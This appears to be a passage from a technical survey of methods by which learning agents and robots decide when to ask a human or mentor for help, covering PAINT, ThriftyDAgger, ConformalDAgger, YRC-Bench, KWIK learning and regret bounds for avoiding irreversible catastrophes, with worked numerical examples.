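Some problems are easy for a person to fix but too rare for anyone to want to watch for them. A robot arm learning to move a mug may push it off the table, and more practice won't bring it back. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls such states irreversible. Its method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the agent can still get back to where it started. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent asks a person to reset the scene.

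The person also labels the states that the agent visited since the last reset, but doesn't have to label them all. Every state after an irreversible state is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the first irreversible state. The person labels the middle state of the record, then the middle state of the remaining half, and so on. A record of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels.

PAINT also discourages the agent from getting stuck. If the lowest ordinary reward is R_min, an irreversible state earns slightly less, R_min − ε, at every step from then on. The discounted total is

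(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ),

which is worse than anything the agent could earn in a reversible state. Xie and colleagues prove a limit on how much an inaccurate classifier can harm the resulting policy, but the limit is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99, a tiny ε and a classifier that is never off by more than 0.01, the possible loss is about 200 points, although no policy can earn more than 100.

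The method greatly reduced the supervision needed in simulated tests. In a maze, 3,260 labels were enough for 200,000 states. An agent learning to place a mug asked for 80 resets and one learning to insert a peg asked for 124, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Requests became rarer as training went on. By contrast, a simulated running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets.

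PAINT requests help only after the agent has entered an irreversible state. In the earlier delivery example, it would call an operator once the robot was stuck in the alley, which is too late if nobody can get it out. The classifier must also be trained on some irreversible states to recognise others. Xie and colleagues warn that if the agent first encounters them late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as reversible and delay the request for a long time.

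### Separate triggers for novelty and risk

Many robots learn by imitation, copying a person's recorded actions without receiving a reward. In interactive imitation learning, a person can take over while the robot works, and the robot later trains on what the person did. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) proposes that the robot ask for a takeover when a state is unfamiliar, or when the state is familiar but the robot is likely to fail.

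For novelty, the method trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the person's actions and measures how much the actions they propose vary. For risk, it trains a critic to predict the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, written Q, and defines

risk = 1 − Q(s, a).

The robot hands over control when either number exceeds its threshold. The risk trigger can catch the delivery robot's difficult crossing, which a novelty detector would miss because the crossing is common. Hoque and colleagues give the example of moving a fork close to someone's mouth, which may be familiar to the robot but leaves little room for error.

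Discounting can distort the risk score. With γ at 0.99, a robot that is certain to reach its goal in 100 steps has a Q of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so its risk score is 0.63. A robot ten steps from its goal with a 60% chance of getting there has a lower risk score, about 0.46. The discount factor has to be very close to 1 in long tasks, or the robot will ask for help just because its goal is far away.

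To hand back control, the method requires a lower risk than the one that triggered the takeover, and a small difference between the robot's proposed action and the person's. The stricter condition keeps control from passing back and forth, like the gap between the two thresholds when changing hands has a price. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

number of takeovers × (delay per takeover + actions per takeover).

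If the delay for each takeover is equivalent to 10 steps, three takeovers of 20 actions each add up to a burden of 90 steps, while one takeover of 60 actions has a burden of 70.

The supervisor sets a budget for how often the robot may ask. With a budget of 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the corresponding score in states that the robot has already visited. Because the robot asks when either score exceeds its threshold, it could have asked in up to 2% of those states. The rate could be much higher in new conditions, since the thresholds are based only on past states.

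Hoque and colleagues report that when the robot could still ask for help during use, it succeeded in every trial, both in simulation and when a real robot routed a cable. In another study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The people performed 58% better on their own task than with the next best method, and the robots performed 80% better.

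The two triggers still don't estimate the deferral gain. A robot that meets a newly painted wall may ask for help because the copies of its policy disagree, even if they all propose safe actions. Hoque and colleagues let novelty trigger a takeover whatever the risk, reasoning that the risk estimate can't be trusted far from its training data. Neither trigger accounts for how well the person would do.

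### How much a person's help adds

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains the request policy with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records without new trials. The records cover how helpful past interventions were and how much progress the robot made alone, so the policy can learn to ask when help is likely to be worth having. Jiang and colleagues tested it in simulation with operators of different skill, then with real people and a physical robot. They report fewer unnecessary alerts, more efficient exploration and better support for inexperienced operators, with no loss of performance for skilled ones.

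Skill matters because a person's correction can easily be worse than the action it replaces. In a study for *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as measured by the estimated return from acting optimally afterwards.

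That measure may understate the benefit of a longer takeover. A stalled robot's next action may look harmless if we assume ideal actions will follow it, but the robot will probably stay stalled if it keeps acting on its own. A person who takes over might still finish the task, even with imperfect aim. A request that brings only a single action may help less, since nearly half of such corrections might not improve on what the robot would have done.

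### Updating a threshold from the expert's actions

An expert's preferences can also change. A person who used to wipe a whiteboard in a straight line may switch to a zigzag, and a robot trained on the straight line cannot see the change in its camera image. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with ConformalDAgger, which adjusts the robot's uncertainty whenever the expert provides an action.

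The robot surrounds each action that it proposes with an interval, which should contain the expert's action a share 1 − α of the time. The width of the interval depends on a number q. As in adaptive conformal inference, a miss widens later intervals and a success narrows them, but here the expert's action is available only on some steps. The update is

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γₜ / pₜ)(errₜ − α) if the expert acts, and qₜ₊₁ = qₜ if not.

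errₜ is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, γₜ is a step size, and pₜ is the probability of receiving the expert's action on that step. Suppose α is 0.1, the step size is 0.01 and the robot receives the expert's action on one step in five. A miss raises q by 0.045, and a success lowers it by 0.005. Dividing by pₜ makes each step with an expert action count five times as much, which compensates on average for the four steps without one. When the interval becomes wide enough, the robot asks for help.

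Zhao and colleagues compared this method with EnsembleDAgger, an earlier one that combines disagreement among several copies of the policy with a classifier that predicts when the robot's action will differ from the expert's. They tuned both methods to ask rarely before anything changed. In a simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the expert's preferred place, and partway through, the expert chose a different place.

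| Change | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's preferred place moves at once | Expert acts on about 60% of steps, up from 20% | Expert acts on about 30% of steps |
| The robot's starting position moves | Similar to EnsembleDAgger | Similar to ConformalDAgger |
| Nothing | Few requests | Few requests |

After the expert changed the goal, ConformalDAgger's extra requests gave the robot more examples of the new behaviour, and the retrained policy matched the expert sooner. When the goal changed, ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's action at most 40% of the time, while EnsembleDAgger's missed it every time. EnsembleDAgger's copies of the policy had all learned from the same old demonstrations, so they still agreed with each other in familiar positions.

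ConformalDAgger could react only because the expert sometimes provided actions without being asked, on 20% of steps in the simulation. Without these actions, a robot whose intervals started out narrow might never ask, and then q would never change. A system that relies on this method needs occasional unprompted checks, even when the robot seems to be doing well.

A trial with a real robot arm gave a similar result. When the person switched from straight lines to zigzags, the arm asked for noticeably more help with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger, and it drew a clearer zigzag after retraining. A third method, LazyDAgger, asked for help similarly in some attempts but not all, so it collected too few examples of the new strategy.

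The expert's actions show which of two possible goals is right, information that CoinRun's training data lacked. But the interval measures only how far the robot's action is from the expert's, and two very different actions may be equally good. The guarantee on the miss rate also holds only in the long run, and Zhao and colleagues point out that real deployments are finite. In the simulation, q restarted with each episode, and each attempt at the task lasted at most 100 steps.

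When the starting position changed instead of the expert's preference, the online update had no clear advantage. The experiment tested only one mild change to the environment, so a more severe one might have shown a difference between the methods.

### When the expert appears only at deployment

All these systems had expert actions to learn from. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) does not provide them. YRC stands for yielding and requesting control, and the benchmark is the final form of the work on novices and experts who take turns controlling one body. Designers have a novice that performs well on its training tasks, along with those tasks, and must produce a coordination policy without access to the expert or the test tasks. At deployment, the policy can use the current observation and the novice's internal features, but not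 the expert's.

The benchmark has 19 environments from three families. MiniGrid consists of puzzles on a grid, such as finding a key to open a door. Procgen, which includes CoinRun, is a set of video games that generate new levels. In CLIPort, a simulated robot arm follows written instructions to move objects on a table.

Each step of expert help subtracts αR̄ from the reward, where α is a weight the user chooses and R̄ is the expert's average reward per step. Since users will choose different weights, Danesh and colleagues plot the average return against α and use the area under the curve as the final score. Suppose the expert earns 10 over an episode of 50 steps, so each step of help subtracts 0.2α, and the novice alone earns 4. A policy that never asks earns 4 at every α, so its area for α from 0 to 1 is 4. A policy that always asks earns 10 − 10α, which gives an area of 5. A policy that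 asks on ten of the 50 steps and earns 9 before the penalty has a return of 9 − 2α, which gives an area of 8. The benchmark estimates the area from six values of α and 1,600 test tasks per environment.

### A rehearsal with a weakened novice

A method for this problem has a proposer, which produces candidate coordination policies, such as the same confidence rule with 20 different thresholds, and a validator, which predicts which candidate will do best in deployment. This prediction is difficult because the novice rarely needs help on its training tasks, so a validator that tested the candidates on those tasks would favour the ones that never ask for help.

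Danesh and colleagues solve this by rehearsing deployment with substitutes:

1. Train a weakened novice with the same algorithm as the real one, but on only a small number of the training tasks.
2. Let the weakened novice play the part of the novice. The real novice, which has mastered the training tasks, plays the expert.
3. Run every candidate policy with this pair on the full range of training tasks, and calculate the area under its curve.
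4. Deploy the candidate with the highest score, now with the real novice and the real expert.

The weakened novice should ideally be as bad at the training tasks as the real novice will be at the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues require only that its return be at most half the real novice's return in training and at most five times the real novice's return in the test. If the real novice earns 10 in training and 2 in the test, a weakened novice that earns 5 is acceptable, although its return is two and a half times the ideal. Rehearsing with it would tend to favour candidates that ask too seldom. Danesh and colleagues left several environments out of the benchmark because they couldn't meet these conditions there.

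Matching the two novices requires knowing how much reward the real novice will earn in the test. Danesh and colleagues regard this as a minimal assumption, since nobody can predict performance in new conditions without knowing something about how they differ from the old ones. A short trial or a similar past deployment might supply this single number, but the operators of the first robot to reach a closed street would have to guess it. They could try each candidate with several weakened novices of different ability and choose one that does reasonably well with all of them.

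### Whether too little training resembles a shift

A weakened novice faces a kind of distribution shift because it learns from a few levels and then plays many others, where it often meets arrangements it has never seen. It may be a realistic stand-in for the real novice if the real novice will fail for similar reasons, for example because the test levels are larger.

The rehearsal is less realistic if training has taught the real novice the wrong goal. In CoinRun with moved coins, for example, a weakened novice would probably fail by hitting obstacles because it lacks practice at jumping, while the real novice jumps well but runs straight past the coin. During the rehearsal the coin is still at the right-hand wall, so running right is always correct and no candidate policy gains anything by asking near a coin. The rehearsal would therefore favour a policy that detects clumsy play, which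 may be rare in deployment.

The two novices may also differ in confidence. Suppose the weakened novice gives its preferred action a probability of about 0.6 when it is about to fail, and the validator picks a threshold of 0.7. After longer training, the real novice may assign 0.95 even when it is about to fail, so it would never ask. Asking for help on a fixed share of steps would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on the novice's confidence.

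The expert's behaviour could also differ. In the rehearsal, the expert learned from the same tasks and by the same algorithm as the novice it helps. A human expert might leave the robot in positions that neither the novice nor the rehearsal expert would have reached.

### What the benchmark found

In an early version of the work, Danesh and colleagues counted 23 methods for proposing policies. They evaluated more than 2,600 policies. The methods include deferring when confidence is low, Deep SVDD, and asking for help at random. For comparison, they trained a coordination policy by reinforcement learning directly on the test tasks with the real expert. Designers couldn't do this in practice, but it shows roughly how good a policy could be.

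No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, so none had a consistent advantage. In several environments, random requests did better than the uncertainty-based methods. The validator had tuned the rate of these random requests, which made them a stronger baseline than random requests at an arbitrary rate. Most methods also performed much worse than the policy trained on the test tasks.

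To find out why, Danesh and colleagues improved one part of the system at a time. An ideal validator would try every candidate on the test tasks with the real novice and expert. If it picked much better candidates than the rehearsal did, the rehearsal would be the weak point. An ideal proposer would learn its candidates from the test conditions. If that led to much better results, the original candidates must have been poor.

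The candidates seemed to limit performance more than the simulated validation did. A proposer trained on the test conditions substantially improved the results in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that the existing methods choose from too simple a class of rules.

A threshold rule can't learn to ask for help when confidence is low near a ledge but not when it is low on open ground, so even the best validator can only select the threshold that works best across both cases. A neural network that takes the whole observation as input could treat the two places differently.

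However, besides a richer class of rules, the better proposer had rewards from the test tasks and practice with the real expert. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement a more flexible policy would achieve without that information. In CoinRun with moved coins, training only on ordinary levels would not teach even a large, flexible network to ask for help near a coin. A fairer test of the explanation would train the same kind of network in the rehearsal, with the weakened novice, and compare it with the threshold rules in deployment.

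The favourable result for the validator calls for similar caution. If the candidates differ only in one threshold, several of them may perform almost equally well, and a rough prediction is enough to choose among them. Candidates that are neural networks could exploit peculiarities of the weakened novice. One might score highly in the rehearsal because it had learned to recognise mistakes that the real novice doesn't make, and the validator could not detect that this advantage would disappear with the real novice.

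### Costs and experts outside the benchmark

The benchmark's experts are close to ideal on the test tasks, which makes asking more attractive than it may be with human experts. In *Q-OIL*, the expert's corrections often failed to improve on the robot's action. With such an expert, a policy that asks whenever the novice is in trouble could request help that adds nothing. The designers would need to know where the expert is strong, and a novice that has no access to the expert before deployment can't learn this.

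Every expert step in an episode also counts the same. Calling the expert for one step at ten different moments counts as much as calling for ten steps in a row, although the interruptions would be harder on a person. Under the burden formula that Hoque and colleagues use, with a delay of 10 steps per takeover, the scattered requests would have a burden of 110 steps and the single takeover 20. Counting every step equally may make random requests look better than they are, because they tend to be scattered.

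The comparison doesn't include ensembles. Disagreement among several copies of a policy can provide information that a single copy's confidence doesn't, and Hoque and colleagues use it for their novelty trigger. The uncertainty methods' poor results in the benchmark are therefore weak evidence against ensembles. However, training several novices takes more computing than training one, and they may all make the same mistake, as they did when the expert moved the cup's destination.

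## Formal guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor

A theorem can cover conditions that no benchmark of coordination policies has tested, provided they satisfy its assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved such a guarantee for classifiers, but their method needs a batch of new inputs before it decides anything. Online learning theory deals with agents that must decide on each input as it arrives. In much of the work on safety in this field, the agent can ask an expert, called a mentor, and the theorems bound both how often it asks and how much worse it does than the mentor.

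### Answering only when certain

An early model of this kind comes from Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, or KWIK for short. An unknown rule assigns an output to every input. The learner has a list of possible rules, called the hypothesis class, and the true rule is on the list. An adversary may choose the inputs. For each one, the learner has two options:

- **Predict the output.** The prediction must be within ε of the truth, and a single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
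- **Reply "I don't know".** The learner then observes the correct output, sometimes with noise.

A KWIK algorithm must keep the probability of a failed run below δ. It must also keep the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron is an instigator, who causes a fight whenever he is in the bar, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The algorithm keeps every pair that fits the evidence so far and makes a prediction only when all of them agree:

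| Who is in the bar | Pairs still possible | Reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cal | 6 | No fight | No fight |
| Ann | 6 | I don't know | Fight |
| Bob and Cal | 2 | No fight | No fight |
| Ann and Bob | 2 | I don't know | No fight |

Ann must be the instigator and Bob the peacemaker, so the owner can now predict every evening. The third row shows that the algorithm can answer some questions before it has identified the rule. It says "I don't know" only when the remaining pairs disagree, so the outcome then rules out at least one of them. Six pairs therefore allow at most five such replies. With 20 patrons there are 380 pairs and at most 379 "I don't know" replies, while an algorithm that memorised each group separately might need about a million.

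Noise increases the number of "I don't know" replies. To estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, Li and colleagues' algorithm outputs "I don't know" 738 times. Forbidding mistakes can also greatly increase the number of these replies. Some rules give "yes" only when every feature on an unknown list is present. With 40 features to choose from, a learner that guesses "no" when uncertain makes at most 41 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million "I don't know" replies. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) study the range between these extremes, where the learner may make some mistakes and give some "I don't know" replies.

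The KWIK guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, so it still holds when different inputs become common. Li and colleagues wanted this property for reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions affect which inputs it sees next. But the guarantee requires that the true rule stay the same and be on the learner's list of candidate rules. Li and colleagues leave open how to proceed when it isn't on the list.

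The reinforcement learning algorithms that inspired KWIK also treat "I don't know" as a reason to explore, so they send the agent into unknown states to collect data. This is sensible only if the agent can get out again. In the earlier delivery example, the agent would have a reason to enter the alley from which nobody can retrieve it.

### Surviving every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor instead of trying unknown actions. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable error, from a crashed vehicle to a serious medical mistake. At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through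 all T steps is the product

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

An agent's average payoff can be high even when the product of its payoffs is very low. If an agent errs on 100 of 10,000 steps and each error has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, its average payoff is 0.9995. The product, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Regret measures how much worse the agent does than the mentor would have done on the same inputs. It is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. If the mentor's actions would have avoided catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent's with probability 0.95, the regret is ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. Standard online learning requires only that regret per step approach zero. Plaut and colleagues require both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks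 the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

The agent never observes the payoffs. In practice it could find out whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely one was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs some way to apply an answer to inputs other than the one it asked about. The assumption that allows this is local generalization. Write π_M(x) for the mentor's action on input x. Then there must be a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

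|μₜ(x, π_M(x)) − μₜ(x, π_M(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety at x if the agent copies the mentor's action from x′. If L is 0.2 and the two inputs are 0.1 apart, copying lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

### Why a mentor isn't enough

Even with local generalization, the agent may be unable to avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

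The proof draws inputs at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other is safe at the section's edges but slightly risky in the middle. Which action is perfectly safe varies independently from section to section, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from a mentor's answer in one.

With a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, the proof uses about 31,600 sections, and the agent can ask about at most 1,000 of them. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has an average risk of only about 8 in a million, but the agent makes nearly 500,000 of them, so its chance of surviving the run is about 2%. With 100 million steps and 10,000 queries, that chance is about 4 in a million.

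### When the regret vanishes

The positive result requires the agent to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The class must be simple enough to learn, in one of two senses:

- **Its Littlestone dimension is finite.** If this dimension is d, a learner that sees the correct action after every step can limit itself to d mistakes, whatever the order of the inputs.
- **Its VC dimension is finite and the inputs are smooth.** At every step, the probability of any region of inputs is at most 1/σ times its share of the whole space. With σ at 0.1, a region that makes up 1% of the space can have a probability of at most 10%.

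The second option covers rules such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance". An adversary could force endless mistakes on such a rule by always choosing a distance that the evidence so far leaves undecided. Smoothness prevents this because the adversary can't choose distances that precisely. The distribution of inputs may still change at every step, even in response to the agent, so the theorem covers many kinds of distribution shift, though not a sudden concentration on a few nearly identical inputs, like the copied letters on which SelectiveNet failed.

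The algorithm combines a standard learning method, called Hedge, with a test of familiarity:

1. Make a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and give them equal weights.
2. At each step, query the mentor with a small fixed probability, however familiar the input is. After such a query, reduce the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the mentor, and select one that fits the answer best.
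3. On the other steps, select a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Note the action that the selected candidate proposes. Among the stored inputs on which the mentor took that action, find the nearest to the current one.
5. If it is close enough, take the action. Otherwise, follow the mentor's action, asking for it if necessary, and store the input with that action.

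Unlike an ordinary novelty detector, the test in steps 4 and 5 depends on the proposed action. If a robot proposes to drive on but the mentor stopped for every similar stored input, the robot asks for help even though the scene is familiar.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, because candidates that often disagree with the mentor lose weight. The distance test limits the harm from each mistake to L times the distance threshold. The total harm is at most the product of these two limits. The designers choose the query rate and the threshold so that this product shrinks as the planned run gets longer. With one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, the agent would query at random on 10% of steps and use a threshold of 0.0001. For a billion steps, the query rate would be about 3% and the threshold about 0.000001.

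If the inputs have n dimensions, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the bound on the share of steps with queries shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Even in one dimension, reducing that bound by a factor of ten requires a run a million times as long. The algorithm is also impractical because it has to go through the list of candidate policies at every step. For the million-step run and a class with VC dimension 3, the bound on the list's size is about 7 × 10¹⁶ policies.

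The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best possible policy, so an agent has no regret when it makes the same mistake the mentor would have made. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies agents that can correct an expert's answer instead of adopting it. Its regret bound includes the losses from requesting the wrong answers and from errors made while the agent learns how to correct them. The bound assumes that the best correction for each expert follows a fixed linear formula.

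The theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy stays the same, so it would not cover the person who switched from wiping a whiteboard in straight lines to zigzags. It limits the total number of queries over the whole run, but it doesn't subtract a penalty for each one or require any particular query to be worth the mentor's time. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2026) does include a penalty for using the expert. Its agent labels inputs one at a time and either calls the expert or guesses without feedback, but all inputs come from one fixed distribution.

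### Actions that can't be undone

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to total reward in Markov decision processes where the agent can't leave some states once it enters them. The agent learns without resets or prior experience.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). Without help, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Some earlier work avoids the problem by comparing the agent with a reference policy on the states that the agent itself reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, since no action would improve its situation. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent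 in the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret includes all the reward the agent loses from then on.

Their proof reduces this problem to simpler ones in three steps:

1. **From full feedback to occasional queries.** Start with any algorithm that learns well when it sees the correct action after every step. Query at random, and let the algorithm learn only from those steps. If it would make at most 5 mistakes with full feedback, it makes at most 500 on average when it queries on one step in 100.
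2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** Add the distance test, so that the agent asks whenever no similar stored state supports its proposed action.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** This step leaves the algorithm unchanged. Plaut and colleagues prove that its regret in the decision process is at most T + 1 times the limit on its regret in the catastrophe problem, measured there as a sum of payoffs instead of a product.

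The third step works because the theorem on catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including payoffs that represent the chance of reaching particular states. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and each mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.0001. The chance that any mistake diverts the agent from the state the mentor's action would have led to is at most 0.002. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and a diversion loses all of them, the expected loss is at most 20 out of a possible 10,000.

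The agent must observe the whole state, know the policy class and measure distances between states perfectly. The policy class and the states must also satisfy one of the two conditions from the catastrophe problem. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next state. The difference is measured by total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.

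This requirement can be demanding even without any danger. If a robot's steering angle exactly determines where it moves, two angles might lead to positions a millimetre apart and still have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, because they never lead to the same position. The assumption would then rule out a mentor who changes angle between states less than 1/L apart. Random variation in the robot's movement would make the outcomes overlap and the requirement less demanding.

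Plaut and colleagues call the agent self-sufficient if the share of steps on which it queries approaches zero as the time horizon grows. The total number of queries may still grow without limit, so the mentor can never leave for good. The bound on that share shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Ignoring constants, the run would need to have this many steps:

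| Dimensions | For queries on 10% of steps | For queries on 1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps in a year. The worst-case limits on how much help the agent needs are high because it needs a stored example near every state it might meet, though a real agent might need far less help. With examples spaced 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten examples, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

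### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable, or there may be too few mentors for the number of deployed systems. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only commit to an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Unlike the agent with a mentor, this one observes a noisy reward whenever it commits, but it learns nothing when it abstains.

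The policy is known to earn a positive reward on one familiar input, placed at the origin, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward from committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so committing only within distance D of the origin limits the loss on any input to at most LD.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an algorithm that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret, measured here against the better option at each step. They also show that caution can't always succeed. Suppose there are 1,000 steps, every input is at distance 1,000 and L is 1. Committing may earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. The agent can find out which only by committing, so it must either risk losing 999 on one step or give up a possible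 total of 1,000.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the familiar input and always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is again the number of dimensions.
3. In each cube, record the average reward from committing. Add a margin for noise and another for how much the reward can vary within the cube.
4. Commit if the total is zero or more. If it is below zero, abstain in that cube from then on.

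For a million steps in one dimension, the radius is about 13.8 and each cube is an interval 0.01 long. If L is 1, a single commitment can lose at most about 14. With an average reward of −2 and margins of 0.5 and 0.01, the total is −1.49 and the agent abstains. With the same margins and an average of −0.3, the total is 0.21 and the agent commits again. Inside the ball, the agent keeps trying the policy until the evidence shows that it is harmful, so most of the agent's caution comes from the radius.

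The expected regret is at most of the order of

(L + s²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

where s measures the noise in the rewards. The first term covers losses while the agent learns inside the ball, and the second covers rewards that it gives up by abstaining outside. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both grow more slowly than T, but the growth can be close to linear. If the chance of an input at distance r or more is 1/r, the agent abstains outside the ball on about 7% of a million steps and still on 3.6% of a trillion.

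The bound is not very informative for short runs. In one dimension, with L + s² equal to 1 and constants ignored, the first term is about 1.9 million for a run of a million steps, while an agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million. For a run of a billion steps, the first term is 43% of the maximum regret from always abstaining.

The algorithm must be given L and the noise level, and each input must come independently from the same distribution. It can handle inputs that are unfamiliar to the existing policy, but the guarantee doesn't cover conditions that keep changing during the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is strictly irreparable, since a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. Abstaining must also be safe, and it wasn't for the delivery robot that stopped in the middle of a police operation.

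### Which states are similar

The results for mentors and for abstention all require a distance under which nearby states are alike in the way that matters. The problem of recognising reward-relevant novelty therefore becomes the problem of choosing that distance.

CoinRun with a moved coin shows why the choice of distance matters. In an image of 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, moving the coin might change 80 pixels by 1, while a new background might change 8,000 pixels by 1. The Euclidean distance from the original image would then be about 9 for the moved coin and 89 for the new background. Any threshold low enough to make the agent ask about the coin would also make it ask about the background.

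Local generalization technically holds here. Two different digital images can't be arbitrarily close, so a large enough L always satisfies the inequality. But the regret bound grows with L. If running past the coin counted as a certain catastrophe, L would have to be at least 1/9. Keeping the harm from each mistake below 0.01 would then require a threshold of about 0.09, and the agent would ask for help if one pixel changed by a tenth of its range.

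If the distance is based on the novice's own features and those features leave out the coin, two states that require different actions can be at distance zero. The inequality then holds only if the mentor's actions in those two states are equally safe, whatever the value of L.

The algorithm's random queries provide some protection. Eventually the agent would make one while the coin was in view, and candidates that ignored the coin would lose weight. This helps when missing a coin only loses some reward. If the first mistake is irreversible, the correction may come too late, and the distance test was meant to prevent such mistakes.

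Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization by arguing that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to intelligence, and they cite research in psychology and education. They add that the distance between situations can be measured in any encoding. In their example, a doctor who can safely ignore a spot 3 mm wide on an X-ray can probably ignore a similar one of 3.1 mm too. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a suitable encoding would place the two spots far apart.

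The agent does not have to construct this encoding or know L. It only needs the distance to the nearest relevant example, which Plaut and colleagues consider a more tractable problem. They add that local generalization resembles Lipschitz continuity, a standard assumption that limits how quickly payoffs can change between inputs and implies local generalization when the mentor is optimal. Some assumption is unavoidable, since they prove that without local generalization the guarantee fails even for policy classes with finite VC dimension and smooth inputs.

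The argument about encoding shows that a suitable distance may exist, but the agent still has to calculate it. A distance measure can place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm spot only if it already reflects the jump in risk at 3 mm. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether standard out-of-distribution detectors measure a suitable distance. They compare needing perfect distances to needing a perfect detector.

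A suitable encoding also has to leave out unnecessary detail, because every additional dimension makes the bound on queries worse. An agent may need far more help if its encoding records the colour of each wall than if it doesn't.

Designers could check a proposed distance by finding pairs of nearby states, asking the mentor what to do in each, and testing in a simulator whether swapping the two actions does any harm. But in the original CoinRun levels, no two states differ only in where the coin is, so a distance that ignored the coin's position could pass this check.

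## Language-model agents that quit or ask

A language-model agent receives instructions in ordinary language and carries them out by writing text, some of which operates tools such as an email account or a payment system. It can also state how confident it is, ask the user a question or explain why it is quitting. Whether it does any of this depends on its prompt and its training, which may reward a lucky guess but not an honest refusal.

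An agent may be unsure about its instruction or about its environment. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent. If the contact list contains two landlords, the agent should ask which one to pay, which the user can answer in a few words. This kind of ambiguity can arise even in familiar conditions. If the payment system has begun to read amounts in cents instead of dollars, the instruction is complete but the environment has changed, which is distribution shift. Asking the user may then achieve little, because the user may not know about the change either.

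### Asking when several plans remain

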